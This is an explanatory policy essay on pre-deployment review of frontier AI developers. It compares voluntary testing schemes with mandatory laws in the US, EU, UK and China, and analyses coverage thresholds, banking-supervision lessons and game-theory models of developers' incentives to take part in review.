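# Voluntary and Mandatory Pre-Deployment Review of AI Developers: When Each Is Adequate

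## What pre-deployment review is and how schemes differ

Pre-deployment review is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its safeguards or its developer's safety practices by someone outside the developer before release. Government bodies, private auditors and research groups all do this work. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test leading models by agreement with the companies that build them. Most reviews concern frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

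The case for outside review rests on a conflict of interest, because a developer decides when its own model is safe enough to sell and gains by deciding early. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how safety teams inside companies face pressure to narrow their checks or sign off too soon so that a launch can go ahead. An outside auditor has no product to launch, but may have other reasons to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

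"Before release" is ambiguous because developers often give a model to selected partners before the public gets it, and they use some models only among their own staff. A review timed to the public launch comes too late for the partners and misses models that stay in-house. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would close this gap. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external use. Developers also keep adjusting a model and the software around it after a review, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

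### The model, the safeguards and the developer

Reviewers who assess the model itself test the limits of what it can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Those who assess its safeguards try to get around the measures meant to keep people from using that ability for harm, such as trained refusals and filters on requests and answers. Those who assess the developer's procedures examine who decides on a release, how well the company protects the model from theft, and whether staff follow the company's published safety policy.

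A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model with dangerous abilities may be safe to offer behind strong filters, but a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without them. Reviewers' tests of the filters offer no protection in that case. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company's risk from one part examined alone.

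The same paper defines several terms that people in the field use loosely. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model or an organisation. Assessment is the general word for either. A frontier AI audit combines verification and evaluation, and depends on deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

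### What "voluntary or mandatory" leaves out

Review is voluntary when a developer may decline or leave it without legal penalty. It is mandatory when the law requires it and punishes refusal. The strictest mandatory form is an approval requirement, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. A disclosure law makes developers publish or report their safety practices but lets them choose those practices. The duties in any scheme can also be tailored to the developer's size or record, or to the model's capability.

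These labels mainly indicate whether the developer must take part. They do not indicate how deep the examination goes or, except for an approval requirement, whether the reviewer can stop a release. People who argue over voluntary and mandatory review often have one of these two questions in mind.

CAISI's testing shows how deep a voluntary review can go. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.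 However, the testing concentrates on national security, which leaves out most of what might go wrong inside the company. The announcement also contains no results, so the benefit of the testing is harder to establish than its depth.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, takes nearly the opposite approach. It binds the developers it covers but leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A developer can comply without any outside testing of its model. SB 53 is strictly a disclosure law, but supporters such as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, value it as a source of evidence for later policy, with government bodies able to check what companies claim. They also write that California will need to strengthen evaluation and assessment.

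Legally required testing can also be shallow if the tester is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal to make CAISI testing compulsory before release, argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. Until CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, the requirement has little force.

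Brundage and colleagues grade audits by depth, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, the auditor takes so little on trust that the audit can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The upper two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a law requiring the top level today would demand an audit that nobody knows how to carry out.

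Access to a model does not necessarily include the power to stop its release. CAISI may see a model with its safeguards removed and still have no authority to hold it back. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the current federal framework in June 2026 and rules out reading its model-testing section as authority for mandatory licensing. But governments have other powers. Ten days after the order, the government took export control action over Anthropic's latest models (BBB National Programs, *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, 2026). The US federal scheme is voluntary on paper, but how voluntary it is in practice is disputed. By late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was voluntary at all among the open questions.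 Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### The schemes in December 2026

The table gives each scheme's formal position. Its first row combines CAISI's agreements, the executive order and a newer White House accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December under the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which describes the accord as "nonbinding". Illinois has its own row because its law adds an independent audit for large frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the California, New York and Illinois laws otherwise nearly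 identical.

| Scheme | Must the developer take part? | What do outsiders examine? | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal voluntary review | No | Models, often with safeguards reduced; company auditors to follow | Not under the order |
| UK AISI testing | No | Models and safeguards, by agreement | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes, above set thresholds | Mainly what developers disclose | No |
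| Illinois law (enacted July 2026) | Yes, above set thresholds | Disclosures, plus an independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers' documentation; regulators may test models | No prior approval, but regulators can restrict a model |
| China's filing and security assessment | Yes, for many services open to the public | The service and its developer's own security assessment | Yes, in practice |
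| Approval bills before the US Congress | Yes, if enacted | Models, through government evaluators or licensed private bodies | Yes, if enacted |

Mandatory review is not always deeper than voluntary review. In the two voluntary schemes, government testers test the model itself, while California and New York require developers to take part but mostly review documents. Illinois falls somewhere in between. Its auditors must be independent and have access to all necessary materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In July, the firm described the Illinois law as the only one in the United States with a third-party audit requirement.

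### Five steps from coverage to public knowledge

For any of these schemes to keep a dangerous model from the public, the rules have to cover the developer, the developer has to submit the model, the reviewer has to find the danger, and the finding has to lead to a repair, a delay or a cancellation. A further step is to tell the public enough to judge the result. This comes too late to fix the model under review, but without it outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier steps worked.

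The steps up to the changed release form a chain, so their chances multiply. Write *c* for the chance that the scheme covers the developer of a dangerous model, *s* for the chance that a covered developer submits it, *f* for the chance that the reviewer then finds the danger, and *a* for the chance that the finding changes the release enough to remove it. The scheme stops the danger with probability

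*c* × *s* × *f* × *a*.

If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, the chance of stopping a dangerous model is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so roughly one in three gets through. If the reviewer finds the danger only three times in ten, seven in ten dangerous models get through even when every other step works perfectly. These figures are invented, but they show why one weak step can make a review ineffective even when the others are strong.

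Each step can fail in a different way. Coverage depends on how the rules define a covered model. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The executive order uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest hacking skill.

Voluntary schemes are most vulnerable at the submission step. Auditing takes money and time, and Brundage and colleagues see a risk that careful developers will carry that burden while the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest members. A legal duty to submit mostly fixes this problem, but it does much less for the next step, testing, because making review compulsory does not improve the reviewer's tests.

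There is encouraging but limited evidence that reviewers find dangers. Brundage and colleagues report that voluntary pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. Nobody can count the dangers that those tests missed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend.

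Those repairs also depended on the developers' willingness to make them. BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, distinguishes review from accountability for this reason. Review lets government and industry exchange information and identify risks, but accountability usually needs more, including standards and a way to check conduct against them. An approval requirement has a direct consequence, since a model that isn't approved can't be released. The Institute for Security and Technology sees legal liability for severe harms as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but notes that the proposal it examined had not yet turned that principle into a workable standard.

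The US federal scheme has been weakest on public disclosure. Officials declared the testing framework finished in August 2026, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details of how a model helps attackers would also help them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Keeping the test's rules secret is harder to justify on those grounds, and it prevents outsiders from knowing what a model has passed.

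### Two senses of "adequate"

A scheme is adequate in an absolute sense if it leaves no more risk than the public has accepted, and in a comparative sense if it does as well as a stricter scheme after accounting for the burdens of both. Those burdens include reviewers' time, delays to useful products and the effort of compliance. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as the level of assurance rises.

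Suppose a country accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm from each release. Voluntary testing leaves a chance of 5 in 1,000. An approval requirement with the same testers and tests leaves 4 in 1,000, because it stops the occasional developer who would have ignored a bad result, but it delays every model by three months. If the country values those three months of use more than the harm avoided, voluntary testing is adequate compared with the approval requirement. In absolute terms, neither scheme is adequate, since voluntary testing leaves five times the accepted risk and the approval requirement leaves four times. Switching schemes would not solve this, but better tests might reduce the risk, or the country might hold such models back altogether.

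Voluntary testing can also meet the public's limit on risk and still be inadequate compared with approval. Suppose voluntary testing leaves a risk of 0.8 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but approval would reduce it to 0.1 in 1,000 at almost no extra cost. Voluntary testing would then be inadequate by comparison because the country could easily remove most of the remaining risk.

Unlike the comparative sense, the absolute sense requires a figure for how much risk the public has accepted, and someone with the standing to speak for the public has to set it. A disclosure law such as SB 53 largely leaves that judgment to developers, along with the choice of safety practices.

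## Which developers and models a scheme covers

Setting a coverage threshold means deciding how much risk to accept, because a model below the threshold can be released without outside review. In the formula above, the threshold determines *c*, the chance of coverage, which depends heavily on what lawmakers choose to measure.

Most frontier laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as their first criterion. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Some laws also consider the company's revenue, as a rough guide to whether it can afford to comply. A capability threshold is based on how the model performs in tests, which is more closely related to the actual danger, but somebody has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the rules apply.

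Lawmakers can also decide coverage by type of use. The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, and China's filing scheme depends partly on whether a service is open to the public. This approach works well for a product with one purpose but badly for a general-purpose model, because the developer can't know before release how customers will use it.

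### The thresholds in the legal texts

Three American states now use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates are included, a rich parent company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

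New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced those thresholds with California's definitions. It also limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, also uses California's figures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted thresholds are materially identical to those in California and New York.

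The EU defines coverage by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission's *General FAQ* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, but may argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters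 and the size or quality of the training data.

The American executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. The order's definition of a covered model includes no compute figure.

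| Scheme | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same; universities exempt for academic research |
| Illinois | Same | Same |
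| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; Commission can designate others | No revenue threshold |
| US executive order | Performance on a classified test of cyber capability | No revenue threshold in the definition |

A company can tell in advance whether the state laws cover it by multiplying chips, speed and hours to calculate its compute, then checking its accounts. It can't do this for the executive order, because the order's test is classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* calls this a "classified yardstick". The classified test could, however, catch an unusually capable hacking model that used little compute.

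A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier moves from the European threshold to the American one in about 17 months, and models behind the frontier follow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. CAISI had done some 40 evaluations in total by May, so a law requiring government testing of every model above the threshold would soon need many more testers or a higher threshold.

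The EU already uses a much lower figure for its lighter duties: its guidelines treat 10²³ operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models at that level when the guidelines came out. It is easier to require paperwork for that many models than to test them all in depth.

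From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. Under SB 53, the department is to favour thresholds that are simple, that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those aims are sensible, but they all favour thresholds based on compute and revenue over those based on measured capability. Singer and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the design choices California faces in implementing the law.

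### The case for sparing small developers

The price of a review depends mostly on the model, and a small company's model can take as long to test as a large one's. Suppose a thorough review costs $2 million. A developer earning $10 billion a year would pay 0.02% of its revenue. A developer earning $10 million would pay 20%, which might lead it to abandon the model or sell itself to a larger rival. A rule meant to restrain the most powerful companies could therefore protect them from competition.

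In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to track the "very most advanced" systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A practical argument for this focus is that experts are scarce, and time they spend on an ordinary model is unavailable for a leading one.

The example supports some relief for small companies, but it doesn't justify a line at $500 million. A company just below that line would pay 0.4% of revenue for the same $2 million review. If lawmakers thought 1% was bearable, they could set the line at $200 million. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability to pay. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing counts as small under all three state laws, even if it trains a model well above 10²⁶ operations. It would still be a frontier developer with some basic duties, but not the more demanding ones.

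The burden on a company also has little to do with whether the review is worth doing. Under SB 53, more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident counts as catastrophic. If a $2 million review lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by 1 in 500, it pays for itself, because $1 billion × 0.002 = $2 million. This is true whether the developer earns $10 billion or $10 million. The smaller developer may be less able to afford the review, but somebody else could pay for it.

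### Whether small means safe

Exempting small developers adds little risk to the public if they can't build dangerous models. This is still a fair assumption at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, so the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably come from a well-funded company. The assumption becomes weaker once that model exists.

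*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

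If a harmful task cost $1 million in computing with today's best model, a 13-fold annual fall in price would bring that to about $77,000 in one year and $6,000 in two. The actual decline would be less regular. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a level of performance first appears, by 66% a quarter, and at about half that rate two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the annual decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

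These figures describe the cost of running a model, while coverage thresholds concern the cost of training one. A large company may have spent heavily to train a model that is cheap to run, in which case the law still covers that model. Falling prices therefore show that more people will be able to afford a given capability, but don't prove that small developers will be able to create it. Comparing downloadable models gives more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A model that fits on one such card is usually far smaller than the leading models and may well have needed much less compute to train.

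Small teams can also skip most of the training by starting from a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it, including to remove its refusals, with a small fraction of the original compute. The state laws appear to leave such a team out. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", and someone who adapts a downloaded model has used very little. Under the European guidelines, which are more explicit, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out that figure and the original was a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead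 of 2 August deadline*. The Commission set a high threshold so that most developers who build on existing models would escape the burden, but people who strip out safeguards escape it too.

New York's amended RAISE Act drops a rule that would have closed part of this gap. The original also applied to distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to JD Supra, it covered distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million. It would have missed models distilled for less, but it would have reached some models that gained abilities without using the compute that first produced them.

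Many foreign developers are plainly large, and on paper the laws cover them. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, and the EU covers foreign companies that place a model on its market. These laws are harder to enforce against a company that has no staff or assets in the jurisdiction and only posts its weights online. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it would still have to collect the money from a company abroad.

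This gap in coverage matters because some of those developers are close to the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between competing models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, while China's Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61%. Popularity with voters is only a loose guide to dangerous capability. The same report also found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones reopened in 2025. Even so, Anthropic's lead is too small for a law that binds only domestic companies to contain a capability for long.

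Exempting small developers is safest for new dangers, since those will probably come from the large companies the law covers. The exemption is riskier for known dangers that those companies keep behind safeguards. A small developer that reaches the same capability a year later and releases it without safeguards may be the first to make it freely available. Reviewing that developer would help only if equivalent weights were not already online.

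### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

American banking offers the closest test of easing oversight by size. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter federal standards. In May 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and gave most banks in that range lighter rules. The reasoning resembled the case for exempting small AI developers, in that compliance was expensive and a mid-sized bank seemed unlikely to endanger the whole system.

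Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Although SVB was below the $250 billion line, the government feared that the panic would spread through the banking system, and it guaranteed all of the bank's deposits that weekend.

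Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023). He and his staff first blamed the bank's directors and managers, then Fed supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had been slow to make it fix them. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

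Barr's team argued that the loosening had made all this worse by changing both the rules and how supervisors worked. The earlier rules would have held SVB to the full requirement for assets it could sell quickly. The team calculated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have been a warning. Because the lighter regime phased in its requirements slowly, SVB would not have faced a Fed stress test until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

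Critics accepted much of the review's account of bad management and slow supervision but rejected the claim that looser rules had contributed to the failure. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had caused it. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that one board member had produced the review and that her colleagues had not reviewed it before publication. She said an independent party should examine the matter. Others pointed out that the Fed's stress tests in those years assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the problem that ruined SVB. Supervisors had also found serious weaknesses under the lighter rules and already had powers to act on them.

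The critics have a good case against treating the loosening as the main cause. Barr's own team conceded that stricter standards might not have prevented the failure, although they thought the bank would have been more resilient. The evidence on working culture came largely from interviews, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 under the old rules. The liquidity calculation is firmer evidence, but finding a shortfall would have saved the bank only if supervisors had acted on it faster than they acted on the bank's other problems.

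SVB's growth is more instructive for AI than the argument over blame. The bank tripled in size within two years, while the rules gave it years to adjust to each new category. AI developers can grow faster than that. The comparison has limits, because SVB had supervisors throughout who could inspect its books and give it orders. An AI developer below a coverage threshold may have no reviewer at all, so setting the threshold in the wrong place is a more serious error.

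### Capability triggers, phased duties and subsidised tests

A capability trigger would cover a small developer as soon as its model could do something dangerous. The problem is that someone must test the model to learn whether it needs testing. A short, cheap screening test could solve this for most models, with a full review only for those that score above a set level. In the earlier example, a $50,000 screen would cost the company with $10 million in revenue 0.5% of its revenue instead of 20%. The screen would have to cover more than hacking, and developers would need to know enough about it to predict the result. The EU's approach is a workable compromise. A compute threshold settles most cases quickly, but developers can argue that their model should be exempt, and the Commission can include a capable model that falls below the threshold.

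Phasing in duties helps a growing company more than imposing them all at once. The state laws already do this to some extent by placing basic duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on those above the revenue threshold. Illinois also adds a grace period. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of its provisions take effect in January 2027, with the independent audits among those that take effect later. Under the engrossed text, audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

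That grace period is longer than it looks because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A developer whose 2028 sales pass $500 million in February would become "large" in January 2029, and its audit duty would begin around April, about 14 months after it passed that mark. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given capability falls about 20-fold in that time. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules similarly. Tying the delay to the developer's next major model, rather than to the calendar, would give the developer time to prepare without letting it release that model before the duty begins.

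Subsidised testing reduces the cost to small companies without making the review less thorough. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws, so a way to collect the money exists, although neither state uses it to test small companies' models. Analysts expect 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027. Reviewing each one once at $2 million would cost $60 million, or 0.06% of large developers' revenue if they together earned $100 billion a year. A fund limited to small companies would need far less. However, funding wouldn't immediately increase the number of experienced testers, and large developers might object to paying for their competitors' reviews.

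These remedies work best together. Lawmakers could require a cheap screen for any model above a fairly low compute threshold, reserve the full review for models with dangerous capabilities, and pay for that review when the developer can't. Someone who adapts a downloaded model at home, or a foreign company that ignores the law, would still escape review. Governments can test those models without permission once the weights are public, but by then anyone can download them.

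## Why developers join voluntary review and why they leave

A developer covered by a voluntary scheme can still decline to take part. The chance that it submits its model, *s* in the formula above, depends on what it expects to gain and lose from review and on what its rivals do.

### What developers gain and lose

Economists have studied the same choice in environmental policy, where governments often ask companies to cut pollution through voluntary agreements. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) describes how companies use these agreements to reduce their regulatory burden, build skills before competitors do and show customers that they behave responsibly.

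AI developers have similar motives. A company can tell a bank or hospital that government experts have tested its model. Government specialists in weapons or cyberattacks may also find flaws that the company's own staff would miss, and the company doesn't have to hire them. A government that buys AI may prefer models that its own testers know.

Agencies can also reward companies for joining. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The 33/50 programme, which asked companies to halve their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals, promised members no relief from normal enforcement. A later programme, Performance Track, offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. An AI scheme could similarly waive some state-required paperwork for models that have been tested.

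Most voluntary environmental programmes in the United States offer less than that. In *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004) report that members usually get technical help, information and public recognition, and that the worst penalty is usually loss of membership. They warn that such programmes may mainly attract companies that would have behaved well anyway. Brundage and colleagues see much the same risk in voluntary AI audits.

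The main drawback of review for developers is delay. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall in prices. At that rate, the cost of matching a given model's performance nearly halves in three months, so a model delayed that long loses much of its advantage. Developers also worry about leaks, especially when testers handle an unreleased model without its safeguards. A written finding that a model is dangerous could also be reported in the press or used in a lawsuit. These drawbacks are easier to accept if every developer faces them. If a rival skips review, a developer that submits may also lose customers.

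### A race in which precautions take longer

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. In the paper's main example, precautions cost 1 unit a round, and a developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast. The two share 4 units of market income each round in proportion to their speed. The race takes about 100 rounds at normal speed, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000 units, which is split if they tie. A developer that skips precautions also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

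The prize is worth 100 units a round, and the other amounts are so much smaller that two simple comparisons give nearly exact results. Here *v* is the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one, and *r* is the careless developer's probability of disaster.

Two careful developers each get half the prize. Two careless ones also split it, but they reach it *v* times as fast and keep it only if they avoid disaster, so each expects (1 − *r*) × *v*/2. The two results are equal when

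*r* = 1 − 1/*v*,

which is 33% for *v* = 1.5. At any higher risk, the developers would both do better if both were careful.

They may still be careless. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, carelessness then spreads if it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and almost nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, again *v* times as fast and only if it avoids disaster. Adding up each developer's two results gives 1/2 and (1 − *r*) × 3*v*/2, which are equal when

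*r* = 1 − 1/(3*v*),

or 78% for *v* = 1.5.

When carelessness has more than a 78% chance of ruining a developer, developers take precautions without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, two developers would both be better off taking precautions, but carelessness spreads anyway. Below 33%, both earn more by skipping precautions, and a rule that punishes all risk-taking leaves them worse off.

The table gives a developer's average earnings per round at a 60% risk of disaster, counting market income and the cost of precautions.

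| Developer's choice | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Skips precautions | 61 | 30.8 |

Skipping precautions pays better whatever the rival does. But when both developers follow that logic, they earn 30.8 each instead of 51.

### Pledges with penalties

Punishing every careless developer could solve the problem in the middle range, but it would do harm when risk is low, and regulators seldom know early on how risky a new technology is. Han and colleagues propose letting each developer choose, before the race, whether to pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer that pledges and then cheats is slowed down as a penalty, while one that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment.

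The successful pledgers in this model take precautions with a fellow pledger and race against a refuser. Leaving aside the cost of making the pledge, at 60% risk a pledger earns 51 with another pledger and 30.8 against a refuser. A refuser earns 30.8 against either, so pledging spreads. At 20% risk, refusers earn 61.6 and a pair of pledgers only 51 each, so refusing spreads and no penalty prevents this. Han and colleagues found this pattern in a population of 100 developers, both when the wronged partner imposed the penalty and when an outside institution did.

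The penalty stops cheats, developers that pledge and then skip precautions. Without it, a cheat would earn 61 and leave its honest partner with 0.6. In one of the paper's cases, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Imposing it slows the honest partner from 1 to 0.7, which is still faster than the cheat. If imposing the penalty reduces the partner's speed to zero, some cheats survive in the population.

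A pledge doesn't change the earnings in the table if nobody can penalise a developer for breaking it. Below a risk of about 67%, a developer that believes its rival's promise earns more by breaking its own, so the model gives little support to pledges without penalties over most of the middle range. Above that level, a developer that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. At 75%, for example, it earns 51 by keeping its promise and 38 by breaking it, so a promise that both sides believe could be enough.

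The pledges Han and colleagues describe are thus voluntary only at the start. A developer that can leave review without legal penalty, as in the American and British testing schemes, has promised less. How well companies keep such promises is an empirical question. Han and colleagues suggest that contracts could make safety agreements binding, and that developers who break them could be penalized through loss of reputation. This penalty would work only if outsiders could see the breach and cared about it, a condition researchers study using models of user trust.

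The model also leaves out harm to the public, since a disaster ruins only the careless developer. If each disaster also does the public harm equal to *h* times a careful developer's share of the prize, the lower cut-off becomes (*v* − 1)/(*v* + *h*). With *h* = 10, it falls from 33% to about 4%. The upper cut-off stays at 78%, because it depends only on the developers' interests. Han (2022) writes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that the low-risk range needs no regulation, but this assumes that developers bear nearly all the harm from a disaster.

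### The threat of legislation

Developers may also accept review to avoid a stricter law. In the standard economic model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator and a company negotiate, knowing that if they don't reach an agreement, the legislature will impose a law with some probability. The company accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the law's cost multiplied by that probability. The regulator accepts any agreement whose net benefit is at least the law's net benefit multiplied by the same probability.

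Suppose a law would require ten weeks of testing for each model. Each week would cost the developer $1 million and be worth $2 million to the public. Voluntary testing costs only $750,000 a week, because the developer can schedule it more flexibly. If the law has a 60% chance of passing, its expected cost is $6 million, so the developer will accept up to eight weeks of voluntary testing. The law's expected net benefit is also $6 million. Each week of voluntary testing has a net benefit of $1.25 million, so the regulator will accept 4.8 weeks or more. If the chance of a law falls to 20%, the two sides can agree only on something between 1.6 and 2.7 weeks.

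Bargaining power determines where in the range they settle. At 60%, the regulator gets eight weeks if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but only 4.8 weeks if the developer makes the final offer.

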